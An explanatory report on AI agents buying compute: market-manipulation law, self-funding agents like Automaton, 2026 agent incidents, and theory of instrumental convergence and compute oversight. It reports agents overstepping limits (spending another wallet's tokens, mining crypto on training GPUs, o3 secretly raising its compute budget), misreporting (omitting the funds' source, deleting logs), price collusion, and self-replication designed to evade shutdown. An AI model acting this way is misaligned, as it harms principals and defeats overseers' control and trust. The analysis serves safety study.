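US law usually requires proof of the trader's intent. To prove price manipulation under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC traditionally has to show that the trader could influence the price, that the price became artificial, that the trader caused this, and that the trader intended to cause it. A CFTC rule adopted in 2011 also covers deceptive schemes, for which recklessness is enough.

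These requirements can be hard to meet. In 2018, a federal judge rejected a CFTC case against DRW, a firm whose bids had raised the settlement price of a thinly traded interest-rate contract in which it held a position. The judge accepted that the bids were genuine and found that the CFTC had not proved the prices were artificial. A buyer of GPU time could likewise argue that it paid more because it needed the machines immediately.

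Suppose a principal tells an agent to maximise the combined profit from its GPU rentals and futures, and the agent discovers by itself that overpaying for a few thousand GPU-hours is profitable. If the agent's written reasoning mentioned the index, that would be good evidence that the purchase wasn't urgent, but little evidence of what the principal wanted. A court would also have to decide whether a program's calculations can count as anybody's intent.

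Recklessness may be easier to prove. A principal that gave one agent both accounts, set no limits on purchases near the settlement date and ignored a warning from the exchange would struggle to claim that the outcome was an accident. The case would be much weaker against a principal that had set such limits and seen no warning.

EU law, which applies to the contracts in Cyprus, depends less on intent. The Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, as well as behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. A regulator could therefore act on the effect of an agent's trades without proving that a person planned them, but it would still have to distinguish those trades from honest purchases at a high price.

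A principal can reduce the risk by using one agent to rent GPUs and another to trade futures, and by hiding the trading agent's positions from the renting agent. This makes the hedge less accurate, because the trading agent may not know exactly how much compute the other plans to rent.

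## AI agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that rents GPUs or trades futures usually spends its principal's money. Some developers want agents to earn their own money and spend it on the models and servers they run on. Wallets and payment systems for this already exist, and a few sellers will deal with software. There is much less evidence that an agent can earn enough to keep itself running.

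### A wallet and a "payment required" message

These agents normally keep their money in cryptocurrency wallets. Any person or program that holds a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it, so an agent does not need a bank account. Agents usually pay in USDC, a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for one US dollar.

The most widely used payment method is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, according to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026). It revives code 402, "payment required", which the web's designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. If an agent wants a weather forecast from a paid service, the purchase goes like this:

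1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The server answers "payment required" and states its price and where to send the money.
3. The agent signs a permission to transfer that sum and repeats the request with the permission attached.
4. The server passes the permission to a "facilitator", a company that checks it, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The server sends the forecast.

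The price is normally fixed, so the agent does not bid. It also has to trust the facilitator, because neither the protocol nor the buyer can check that the facilitator works correctly. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists rivals to x402 from Google, from Visa, and from Stripe with Tempo Labs. It names Cloudflare and Amazon's AI service Bedrock among the products that have built in x402.

Sellers of compute can also accept payment from software. According to the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, Conway Cloud rents servers and access to AI models to programs that pay in such tokens. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, cautioned that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could provide these services at a meaningful scale. io.net, which rents out GPUs pooled from many owners, has also aimed its Agent Cloud product at programs that pay for their own computing.

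### 136.7 million payments, mostly in circles

Supporters often cite the number of x402 payments as proof that agents are already trading with one another. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

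The researchers then traced where the money came from and where it went:

| Who received the money | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| The payer itself, or a closed group of linked wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| A wallet linked to the payer's, in a group that was not fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| A wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one case, somebody put in $10,000 and divided money among 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received about $416,000 and sent 98% of it back to the funder, so the same dollars circulated many times.

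Such payments are very cheap to make because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees, roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. Some of the linked wallets may belong to platforms that hold money for real customers, so the researchers don't call all of this activity fake. They put independent trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments shown to have reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. Even those payments may not have come from AI agents, since ordinary software can make them too.

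The sellers' incomes matter more for an agent meant to support itself through this trade. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base named only 811 distinct recipients, and 624 of those had ever received a payment. The median recipient of these 624 had earned $3.96 in total, which would run an agent that costs $30 a day for a little over three hours.

### Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen published Automaton, open-source software that combines these parts. Its documentation calls it "the first AI that can earn its own existence". The person who launches a copy gives it a name and a starting instruction. The software then creates a wallet and runs a language model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its balance and history, selects an action, uses a tool and processes the result. A separate timer keeps checking the balance while the loop is paused.

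The balance determines how the agent may run:

| Tier | What changes |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses the best available models and checks for work often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops tasks it can do without |
| Critical | It makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

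These tiers ration the money left in the wallet. They don't prevent an agent with a full wallet from wasting money, so a creator who wants a firm spending limit has to deposit less.

An automaton with enough money can copy itself by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing the copy's starting instruction. The copy then makes its own decisions, though the two can exchange messages. An automaton can also rewrite its own code. The software logs each change for the creator to audit, limits how fast changes can happen and blocks edits to a file containing three ranked rules. First, the automaton must never harm people, even to keep running. Second, it may earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. Third, it must not deceive anyone, but it doesn't have to obey strangers.

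These rules are less binding than Conway Research suggests by calling them immutable. A language model has to interpret them, and anyone can copy the open code and delete the rules file before launching an agent. The critical tier also makes an agent look for "any path to revenue" just when obeying the rules is most likely to end its operation.

Wen claimed in an interview that thousands of automatons were running within days, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said he was loading server credit $1,000 at a time, the agents were using it up within minutes, and he had reached the limits of his personal credit cards. The agents may have paid some of the money back, but his account is better evidence of demand for compute than of agents covering their costs.

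### The case for building it in public

Wen argues that AI models are already intelligent enough to do useful work, but that needing a person to log in or approve each payment holds them back. He expects people to build self-funding agents anyway and thinks it is safer to build them openly, where others can watch how they develop, than in private.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected two days after the launch. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he opposed "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" and wrote that at present this produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people. An agent that reports to nobody for weeks can spend that time on things no one wants. COAI Research's *Position* connects the project with gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could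 lose influence as AI systems take over economic roles.

Christopher is uneasy that Automaton is designed to survive rather than to finish a task, given how far some models have gone in tests to avoid shutdown. But he thinks more people should run such experiments, preferably in controlled settings, and cites the developer Nader Dabit's view that experimentation has always been the spirit of cryptocurrency.

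Open code lets outsiders inspect the design, but they can learn much less from it about what thousands of separate copies are doing. Wen was vague about which ways of earning money worked, because agents with a profitable strategy have a reason to keep it secret. This secrecy weakens his argument, since the public would most need to watch the successful agents.

### What a self-sovereign agent would need

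Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan and act without continuing human participation. The researchers, from Singapore and Berkeley, list four properties such an agent must have. Across two versions of the paper, they judge the state of each roughly as follows:

| Property | What already exists | What is still missing |
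|---|---|---|
| It works without live supervision | Agents that finish large software projects with little guidance | Reliability over long jobs, where early errors build up |
| It earns and spends enough for its own upkeep | Wallets, sellers that accept tokens, some small earnings | Evidence of lasting profit in an open market |
| It can move or copy itself, so no single party can easily shut it down | Ordinary tools for setting up cloud servers | A dependable way to keep paying for new machines |
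| It adapts when conditions change | Methods for testing an update and undoing it | Updates that don't damage what worked before |

An agent that only earns enough to pay for its computing still depends on its host, and whoever controls that machine can stop it, however much money it has. Copying itself to other machines removes that dependence. Qu and colleagues reserve the term "fully self-sovereign" for agents that can pay for their own computing, copy themselves and adapt.

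In the March 2026 version of their paper, Qu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents produced enough value on a range of tasks to cover their operating costs, but warn that real markets are harder. In the April version, they stress that even leading agents had completed only 2.5% of the freelance-style projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real commissions. That figure comes from 2025 systems, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

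Both versions of the paper conclude that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility. The paper makes a good case that the separate parts exist, but it offers much less evidence that anyone has made them work together at a profit.

### Break-even and growth

How long an agent's money lasts depends on a simple division:

days left = starting sum ÷ (daily cost − daily revenue)

An agent that has $100, costs $5 a day to run and earns nothing will run out of money after 20 days. If it earns $1 a day, it lasts 25 days. It can continue indefinitely only if it earns at least $5 a day on average, and it needs some savings to cover weeks when it earns less.

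Qu and colleagues count model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts as costs. Failures can turn an apparently profitable job into a loss. If a job pays $10 and each attempt costs $4, an agent that always succeeds makes $6 per job, but one that succeeds one time in three spends $12 on average to earn $10.

An agent that breaks even can keep running but can't pay for a copy of itself. Suppose the agent now earns $6 a day, its costs are still $5 a day, and a copy needs $60 for setup and a starting balance. The agent can then fund one copy every 60 days. If agents last an average of 50 days before a ban, a crash or a bad month ends them, each produces fewer than one copy on average, and their number shrinks. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which agents must launch copies faster than others take them down.

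The developer's share also affects how quickly an agent can fund a copy. The paper describes three arrangements: copies keep everything they earn, all copies share the developer's wallet, or each copy pays the developer part of its surplus. If the developer in the example takes half, funding a copy takes 120 days instead of 60. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the money.

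### 79 days and one paid job

A blogger that says it is an AI agent has published its accounts. samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports a budget of $30 a day. Its only income came from building a bot for a client in the second week. Revenue covered about 2% of costs:

- Average revenue was $50 ÷ 79, or about 63 cents a day.
- The daily loss was therefore $29.37.
- A starting sum of $300 would last 10.2 days at that rate, compared with 10 days for an agent that earned nothing.

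To break even, the agent would have needed either a $50 job every 40 hours or six sales a day of its $5 essay collection.

According to the agent's report, two publishing platforms closed its accounts without explanation, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and a listing on another site brought no work. All its sources of income had failed within 40 days.

No one has independently checked this account, and a person may have written some or all of it. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it may be the amount available rather than the amount spent. The article also asks readers to buy the essays, which gives its author a reason to tell a sad story. But people in this field more often exaggerate success, and the tiny earnings fit what Ling and colleagues found in the x402 catalogue.

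Tiphis, an agent on Conway Cloud, gives a more optimistic account with fewer numbers in *Surviving as an AI Agent*. It lists "revenue models that actually work" after more than 230 hours of operation, but doesn't say how much any of them earned. Tiphis had about $7.61 left. It had launched 371 worker agents for short tasks, and all had stopped, some because of network problems or because they ran out of credit.

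### Tests with somebody else keeping the accounts

Zhang and Shang (*AI Agent Economics*, 2026) put groups of six agents in a simulated economy where the software recorded every payment. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", paid 3 a day plus 0.08 for every model call, and stopped running when it reached zero. Agents could gain energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, which paid 14, 22 or 34 units. Each group could attempt three puzzles a day for 25 days.

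In the 12 main groups, agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Their recorded activity implies costs of about 3,840 units, so income covered roughly a quarter of their costs. The average agent spent about 4.9 units a day and earned 1.2. By the formula above, 38 units would last a little over ten days at that rate, and the agents lasted 11 days on average.

Agents also gave energy to others that were about to run out. Of 34 such transfers, 32 left the recipient with more energy than the next daily charge. The transfers kept individual agents going but did not increase the group's total energy. Pooling money among copies of a real agent would have the same limit.

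The simulation bears on Christopher's worry about survival as a goal. Removing the instruction to survive from four groups made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. When the researchers instead made a zero balance harmless, transfers fell from 41 to one. The result is tentative because there were so few groups, but it suggests that rewording an agent's instructions may affect its behavior less than changing what happens when its money runs out.

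Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock and set prices, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks available online for $15. Anthropic reported later that year that newer models and better tools had largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, though staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. To pay for its own computing, an agent running a shop like this would also have to earn enough to cover the cost of running the model.

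Models have progressed faster in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version, where they start with $500 and run a vending machine. When the second edition, which covers a year of trading, launched in November 2025, the best model finished with about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and not paid it, and had coordinated prices with rivals in a version with several competing machines. The profits show that models can manage stock and prices over a long period, but are weaker evidence that they can find customers, since the simulation supplies the customers.

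The UK AI Security Institute has separately tested AI models' ability to acquire money and compute and to set up copies of themselves. In its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These tests measure whether an agent can complete individual steps, but none requires it to earn more than it spends over several months, so an agent could pass them all and still go bankrupt.

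### What would make self-funding pay

Lower costs alone would not have allowed the 79-day agent to pay for itself. Tiphis claims that switching to a smaller model saves about 90% on model calls. That would have cut the agent's costs from $30 a day to $3, still nearly five times its reported income, and a weaker model might also have won less work.

Other figures come closer to break-even. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its developer says can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that model would have $32 left for servers, fees and failures. But the figures come from different systems, and the blog income may not have lasted after that week.

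Falling costs also help the agent's competitors. A customer who wants an article or a small program can use the same AI model directly and pay only for the computing. To charge more than that, an agent needs something the customer can't easily get elsewhere, such as an audience, unusual data, or a tool that already works. Copies of a successful agent would compete for the same customers and drive down the price. Similarly, buying more advertising raises the cost of each new customer.

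An honest agent would also find it hard to prove its worth to strangers, because reputations are easy to fake. Automaton registers each agent under ERC-8004, a public standard for agents' identities and customer ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined over 170,000 registrations on three blockchains and found that only 3–15% had a valid description and at least one live service. On Base, where automatons register, inventing or ruining a reputation typically cost less than a third of a cent. The study flagged 91% of reviewers there as probably fake or coordinated, and removing their ratings left 87% of rated agents with no valid feedback.

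An agent may earn more from dishonest work than from honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue could drift into spam or phishing without anyone planning it. It might also take resources without permission, as some agents have already done.

Even an agent that finds customers still depends on several companies. Qu and colleagues say that nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain itself, but the issuer of USDC can freeze the tokens in it. Conway Cloud offers models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its customers would lose access to the best ones if those companies stopped supplying it. The agent also needs a company to rent it servers, and proposed rules would require some of those companies to verify the people behind their customers.

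Running an openly available model on rented GPUs would remove the dependence on AI companies, but it is expensive for a small business. At the October 2026 price of $2.77 an hour, renting one H100 continuously costs about $66 a day, more than twice the daily budget of the agent that earned $50. The largest open models need several H100s.

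## Incidents in which AI agents spent or took resources without permission

Developers built the self-funding agents to handle money, but in four incidents that became widely known in 2026, agents with ordinary jobs ran up bills their principals did not expect or used resources nobody had given them. OpenAI and the researchers behind Alibaba's ROME described their own systems' behaviour. A member of the affected network wrote up the Amazon case, and only secondary reporting is available for the Codex case.

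### Five large servers for a small job

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 asked the administrators for help joining. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, quotes the request, which came from "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. The agent had a deadline because its AWS key would expire the following week.

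The operator had given the agent full access to AWS, according to InfoQ (2026). The agent planned to scan the network "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity" and rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus equipment to spread traffic among them. A small server costing $5–10 a month could have done the job, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). When errors interrupted the setup, the agent kept rerunning the same setup file, adding more machines each time.

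The repetition probably cost more than the choice of servers. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, five servers would cost $240 a day. AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30 after about a day, roughly 27 times as much. Network traffic may explain part of the difference, since some DN42 members tried to waste the agent's time and data.

The charge alerted the operator, who stopped the agent and asked the network's members for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The agent told the administrators that it needed its user's explicit permission to write code in shared repositories, but it apparently did not need permission to rent a server.

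Outsiders can't check much of this. Logan Kelly notes on the blog of the software company Waxell that the story depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. Cross names Lan Tian as the operator, apparently by mistake.

### 826 tasks from one request

The evidence is weakest for the incident with the largest reported bill. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), on 10 July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check the user interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 further tasks, switched to a more expensive model without asking, and worked on servers, logins, audits and the product's release. The user had set no spending limit or alert, and noticed only after the agent had used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

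Cross doesn't name the user and says the agent deleted most of its logs. The remaining figures are hard to reconcile. One group of 104 tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, ran about 100 Codex agents with the company's approval and used 603 billion tokens in a month. He estimated that this would have cost about $300,000 at normal speed, or 50 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the 104 tasks would have cost about $74,000, leaving only $4,000 for the other 722. This is a rough check because the models differ, but the token counts or the estimate could easily be wrong.

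The estimate may also differ from what the user paid. Tom's Hardware reports that a $200 monthly subscription bought $5,000–6,000 worth of Codex use at OpenAI's standard prices.

Similar faults occurred around that time. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated a rapid loss of Codex users' allowances in late June and found excessive code reviews, faulty task-splitting and repeated retries in the background. OpenAI reversed the responsible changes before the July incident. The journalist Reed Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes a Codex agent that repeatedly reviewed the same data while he was travelling. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day, totalling nearly $500. These cases make the larger one more plausible but do not confirm it.

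### ROME mines cryptocurrency

According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), researchers at Alibaba trained ROME, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to plan and carry out coding tasks. During training, the model used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. It also got around the limits of its test environment.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* quotes the researchers as saying that ROME's behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction". Internal security alarms went off, as Supercar Blondie's *Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency without permission* also reports. The researchers write in *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on ROME, that they first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but then found that the alerts coincided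 with periods when the model was running code.

According to the paper, the mining raised operating costs and was a side effect of training a model to use tools. The researchers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. The account is first-hand, but only the researchers could see the full training records.

### Someone else's test money

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and get its programs running on Sepolia, a network where developers test applications for the Ethereum blockchain. Sepolia's tokens have no market value, but publishing a program there still requires a fee, and OpenAI had not supplied any funds for it.

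The model first tried to get free test tokens. When that failed, it checked 362 addresses whose secret keys anyone could work out, and paid the fee from one that had enough. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model raised doubts in its written reasoning about whether this was ethical, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". The final report to OpenAI left out where the money came from.

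OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). OpenAI has since added restrictions on internet access during such work and alerts for its security staff. *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the size of the payment is unknown because OpenAI removed it from the published report.

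According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI warns in its misalignment report that a model may rely on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's consent. The tokens had no value, which reduces the harm. But the model used their lack of value to justify the payment, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would have done with real money.

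### What went wrong in each case

The four incidents have different main causes:

| Incident | Main cause | Other likely causes | Ordinary purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS servers | No spending limit | Repeated setup after errors, poor judgement of the job's size | Yes |
| Codex tasks | A misread scope | No spending limit, possible software faults | Yes, of a metered service |
| ROME | Behaviour learned in training | Weak limits on the test environment | No, it diverted GPUs |
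| Test wallet | Use of funds beyond its authority | A task that needed money the model didn't have | Partly: a normal fee, paid with someone else's tokens |

The AWS and Codex agents made purchases that their accounts allowed. A spending cap would have limited both bills, but it would not have helped in the other two cases, because the wallet model already had a budget of zero and ROME bought nothing. None of the four agents is known to have manipulated a price or colluded with other bidders.

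The least certain entry in the table is the misread scope of the Codex request. If faulty software split that request into hundreds of tasks, the model may have interpreted each one reasonably and still run up an enormous bill.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the testing organisation METR, scores 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and what it did to hide this. The wallet case looks serious by those measures, even though the tokens were worthless. The AWS agent cost its principal thousands of dollars but might score low, because it announced its plans and there is little sign that it knew its actions were unwanted.

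### Why almost any goal may call for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system can seek money or machines without valuing them for their own sake. He reasons that all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. In his view, even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources at other people's expense unless its designers took special care.

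The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental ones, including staying in operation and acquiring resources. The argument for resources has four steps:

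1. The agent chooses whatever makes its final goal most likely.
2. Extra resources let it do more things, and it can leave them unused if they don't help.
3. It can therefore do at least as well with them as without them, and often better.
4. It will acquire them whenever the benefit to its goal exceeds the cost to that goal.

The fourth step depends on which costs the agent's goal includes. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a principal, and renting another server would cost $50 and raise the chance of success from 98% to 99%. The extra chance is worth only $1, so the principal should not rent the server. An agent whose only goal is to finish the job ignores the $50 and rents it.

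An agent with a modest goal may still have an incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. If using resources had no downside for the agent, it could keep using them to check that it had made 32 and that each met the specification. It would stop sooner if its goal penalized using resources to check, or if its principal accepted "probably 32".

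### Two ways to make the argument precise

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world divided into regions, some of which don't matter to the agent. Suppose the agent cares only about region A and can spend one unit of resources to extract five from region B. It gains four units to use in A and loses nothing it values, so it takes B's resources. This conclusion requires that the extraction produce a surplus, that the surplus improve the result in A, and that the agent not care about B.

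In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead ask how many possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can go left to a single final outcome, W, or go right and then choose among X, Y and Z. Its goal values the four outcomes at 10, 5, 3 and 1 in some order, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible goals. W is worth 10 in six of them, and X, Y or Z is worth 10 in the other 18, so going right is best for three quarters of the goals.

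They define an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average best value is

number of reachable outcomes ÷ (number of reachable outcomes + 1)

An agent with one reachable outcome can expect 1/2, one with three can expect 3/4, and one with nine can expect 9/10. Money usually adds outcomes, so it increases power in this sense, but each added outcome increases it by less. The paper's theorems also cover more complicated worlds that have a similar symmetry between the outcomes on each side. The main results concern agents that choose perfectly, but in a 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli extended the approach to many imperfect decision-makers whose aims are easy to redirect.

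### What critics dispute

We can learn little about a particular agent by counting possible goals unless its goal is like a random draw from the list, and developers and users don't choose goals at random. An instruction to scan a network for under $10 and then stop could well be one of the exceptions, like the six orders in which W is best.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds support for only part of what Bostrom claimed. In his analysis, rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources. Gallow and Turner and colleagues both find a preference for keeping options open, but they differ on how often acquiring resources is a way of doing so.

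David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such results fall well short of showing that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. More money may be useful to an agent but not worth a conflict with people. An agent that takes other people's resources risks losing its account, its customers or its ability to operate, so honest trade may serve its goal better. Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument can accommodate this, because those losses would also set back the agent's goal, but it then predicts theft only where the agent expects to avoid them.

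Eric Drexler, whose early work on computational markets appears above, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can provide services through bounded tasks, each with limited time and resources. An agent that will stop when its task ends has little use for surplus resources. The AWS agent had a bounded task but no limit on its spending, so it matters whether principals actually set the limits Drexler describes.

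It is also unclear whether trained models pursue goals consistently enough for the theorems to apply. Turner himself later argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Defenders of the original argument can reply that, even if the system doesn't want anything in particular, training that rewards completed tasks will also reinforce habits that helped to complete them, which may include taking money or compute. This reply depends on what training encourages rather than on the number of possible goals, and experiments can test it.

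### Using resources and stockpiling them

The incidents are relevant to two versions of the argument. In the weaker version, an agent acquires whatever its current task seems to require, even without permission. In the stronger version, it gathers more resources than the task requires in order to have more power later. A large bill is evidence for the weaker version at most, unless the agent also kept some of the resources or prepared to use them afterwards.

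The AWS case looks mainly like simple overspending. The agent was setting up servers for the scan, and the duplicates came from failed attempts. Its plan for "redundancy and fail-over capacity" in a one-off job resembles Bostrom's paperclip example, since this would add extra certainty at a cost that the agent's instructions apparently didn't address. But idle duplicates are a poor stockpile, because the charges to the principal's credit card grow every hour.

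**The Codex case**, if the report is accurate, suggests that the agent misunderstood the task or that the software was faulty. The agent used up the tokens immediately and kept nothing to spend later. Deleting the logs might suggest concealment, but it could also have been routine tidying, and an investigator would need those logs to tell which.

The wallet case is the best evidence for the weaker version. The model needed money to finish an ordinary programming task, recognised that it might not have permission, and spent somebody else's tokens anyway. Nothing published suggests that it saved any for later. It didn't disclose where the money came from, which is worrying but doesn't show that it planned to gather more.

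In a controlled test with a similar result, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 an urgent machine-learning task and a compute budget of 100 units. The model raised the allowance for part of the work to 500 and hid the change, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. The limit was explicit, so a missing cap cannot explain what happened. However, the extra compute went to the assigned task, and o3 dates from 2025.

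**ROME** comes closest to the stronger version because its coding tasks had no obvious need for cryptocurrency, and coins can be saved. The model didn't pay for the GPU time, so even inefficient mining would have benefited a system trying to acquire money. But the published account gives no evidence that ROME controlled the proceeds, planned to spend them or connected them to a goal. It may have reproduced a common use of GPUs that it had learned from text and code. The researchers described the mining as a side effect, which fits either explanation.

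Commentators have readily applied the stronger language. Discussing other OpenAI disclosures from July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on Substack as thezvi, said that models that get around restrictions to complete assigned tasks show "early forms of instrumental convergence". That description fits the wallet case if it means only that the model treated money as a means to an end.

Four incidents also aren't enough to tell how common this behavior is, because companies and journalists report failures, and nobody has published how often agents doing similar tasks stopped and asked for money. A better test of the stronger version would give agents enough resources to finish a job, make extra compute available, and record whether they took it, kept it after the job ended and used it for something else. Researchers could then vary the task. If agents gathered compute during very different tasks,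 but not when it would be useless afterwards, a common instrumental goal would be a more plausible explanation than a habit learned from one kind of training.

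## Proposed rules for AI agents in markets: identity, budgets and responsibility

No law required the AWS and Codex users to set a spending cap. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed other controls on what agents buy, including identity checks on people who rent compute, signed permissions for purchases and a separate currency for agents. Courts and legislatures also have to decide who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

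### Checking who rents the chips

A know-your-customer rule requires a seller to verify who a buyer is before serving it. Banks do this to detect money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same requirement for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI computing.

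Under the proposal, the US government would set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer buys. When a customer approached it, the provider might have to:

1. collect the company's registration documents and the names, birth dates and home addresses of its owners and key staff
2. check these against government registers and lists
3. ask what the computing is for, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer
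4. report customers that match a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear.

Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could measure use without reading anyone's code or data. They can also cut a customer off at any time, as Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*.

Egan and Heim briefly consider AI agents in a footnote, where they imagine a model that spreads like a computer worm and acquires compute to copy itself. They recommend making sure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity, but almost all rentals by such a model would fall below their scheme's threshold.

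### Why a training threshold misses small rentals

Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computing that went into models such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the threshold would be about

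2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.6 million H100-hours

At the October 2026 price of $2.77 an hour, that much computing costs about $15 million. Agents could rent a great deal without coming close:

| Rental | H100-hours | Cost | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a month | 730 | $2,022 | 0.01% |
| One GPU for a year | 8,760 | $24,265 | 0.16% |
| Eight GPUs for each of 100 copies, for a month | 584,000 | $1.6 million | 10.5% |

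To cover the customer who rents one GPU for a month, the government would have to lower the threshold by a factor of about 7,600, and the checks would then also apply to students and small companies. Egan and Heim oppose a threshold low enough to cover every AI model, because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They also leave aside most computing used to run models rather than train them, but an agent that rents machines for its own copies mainly needs that kind of computing.

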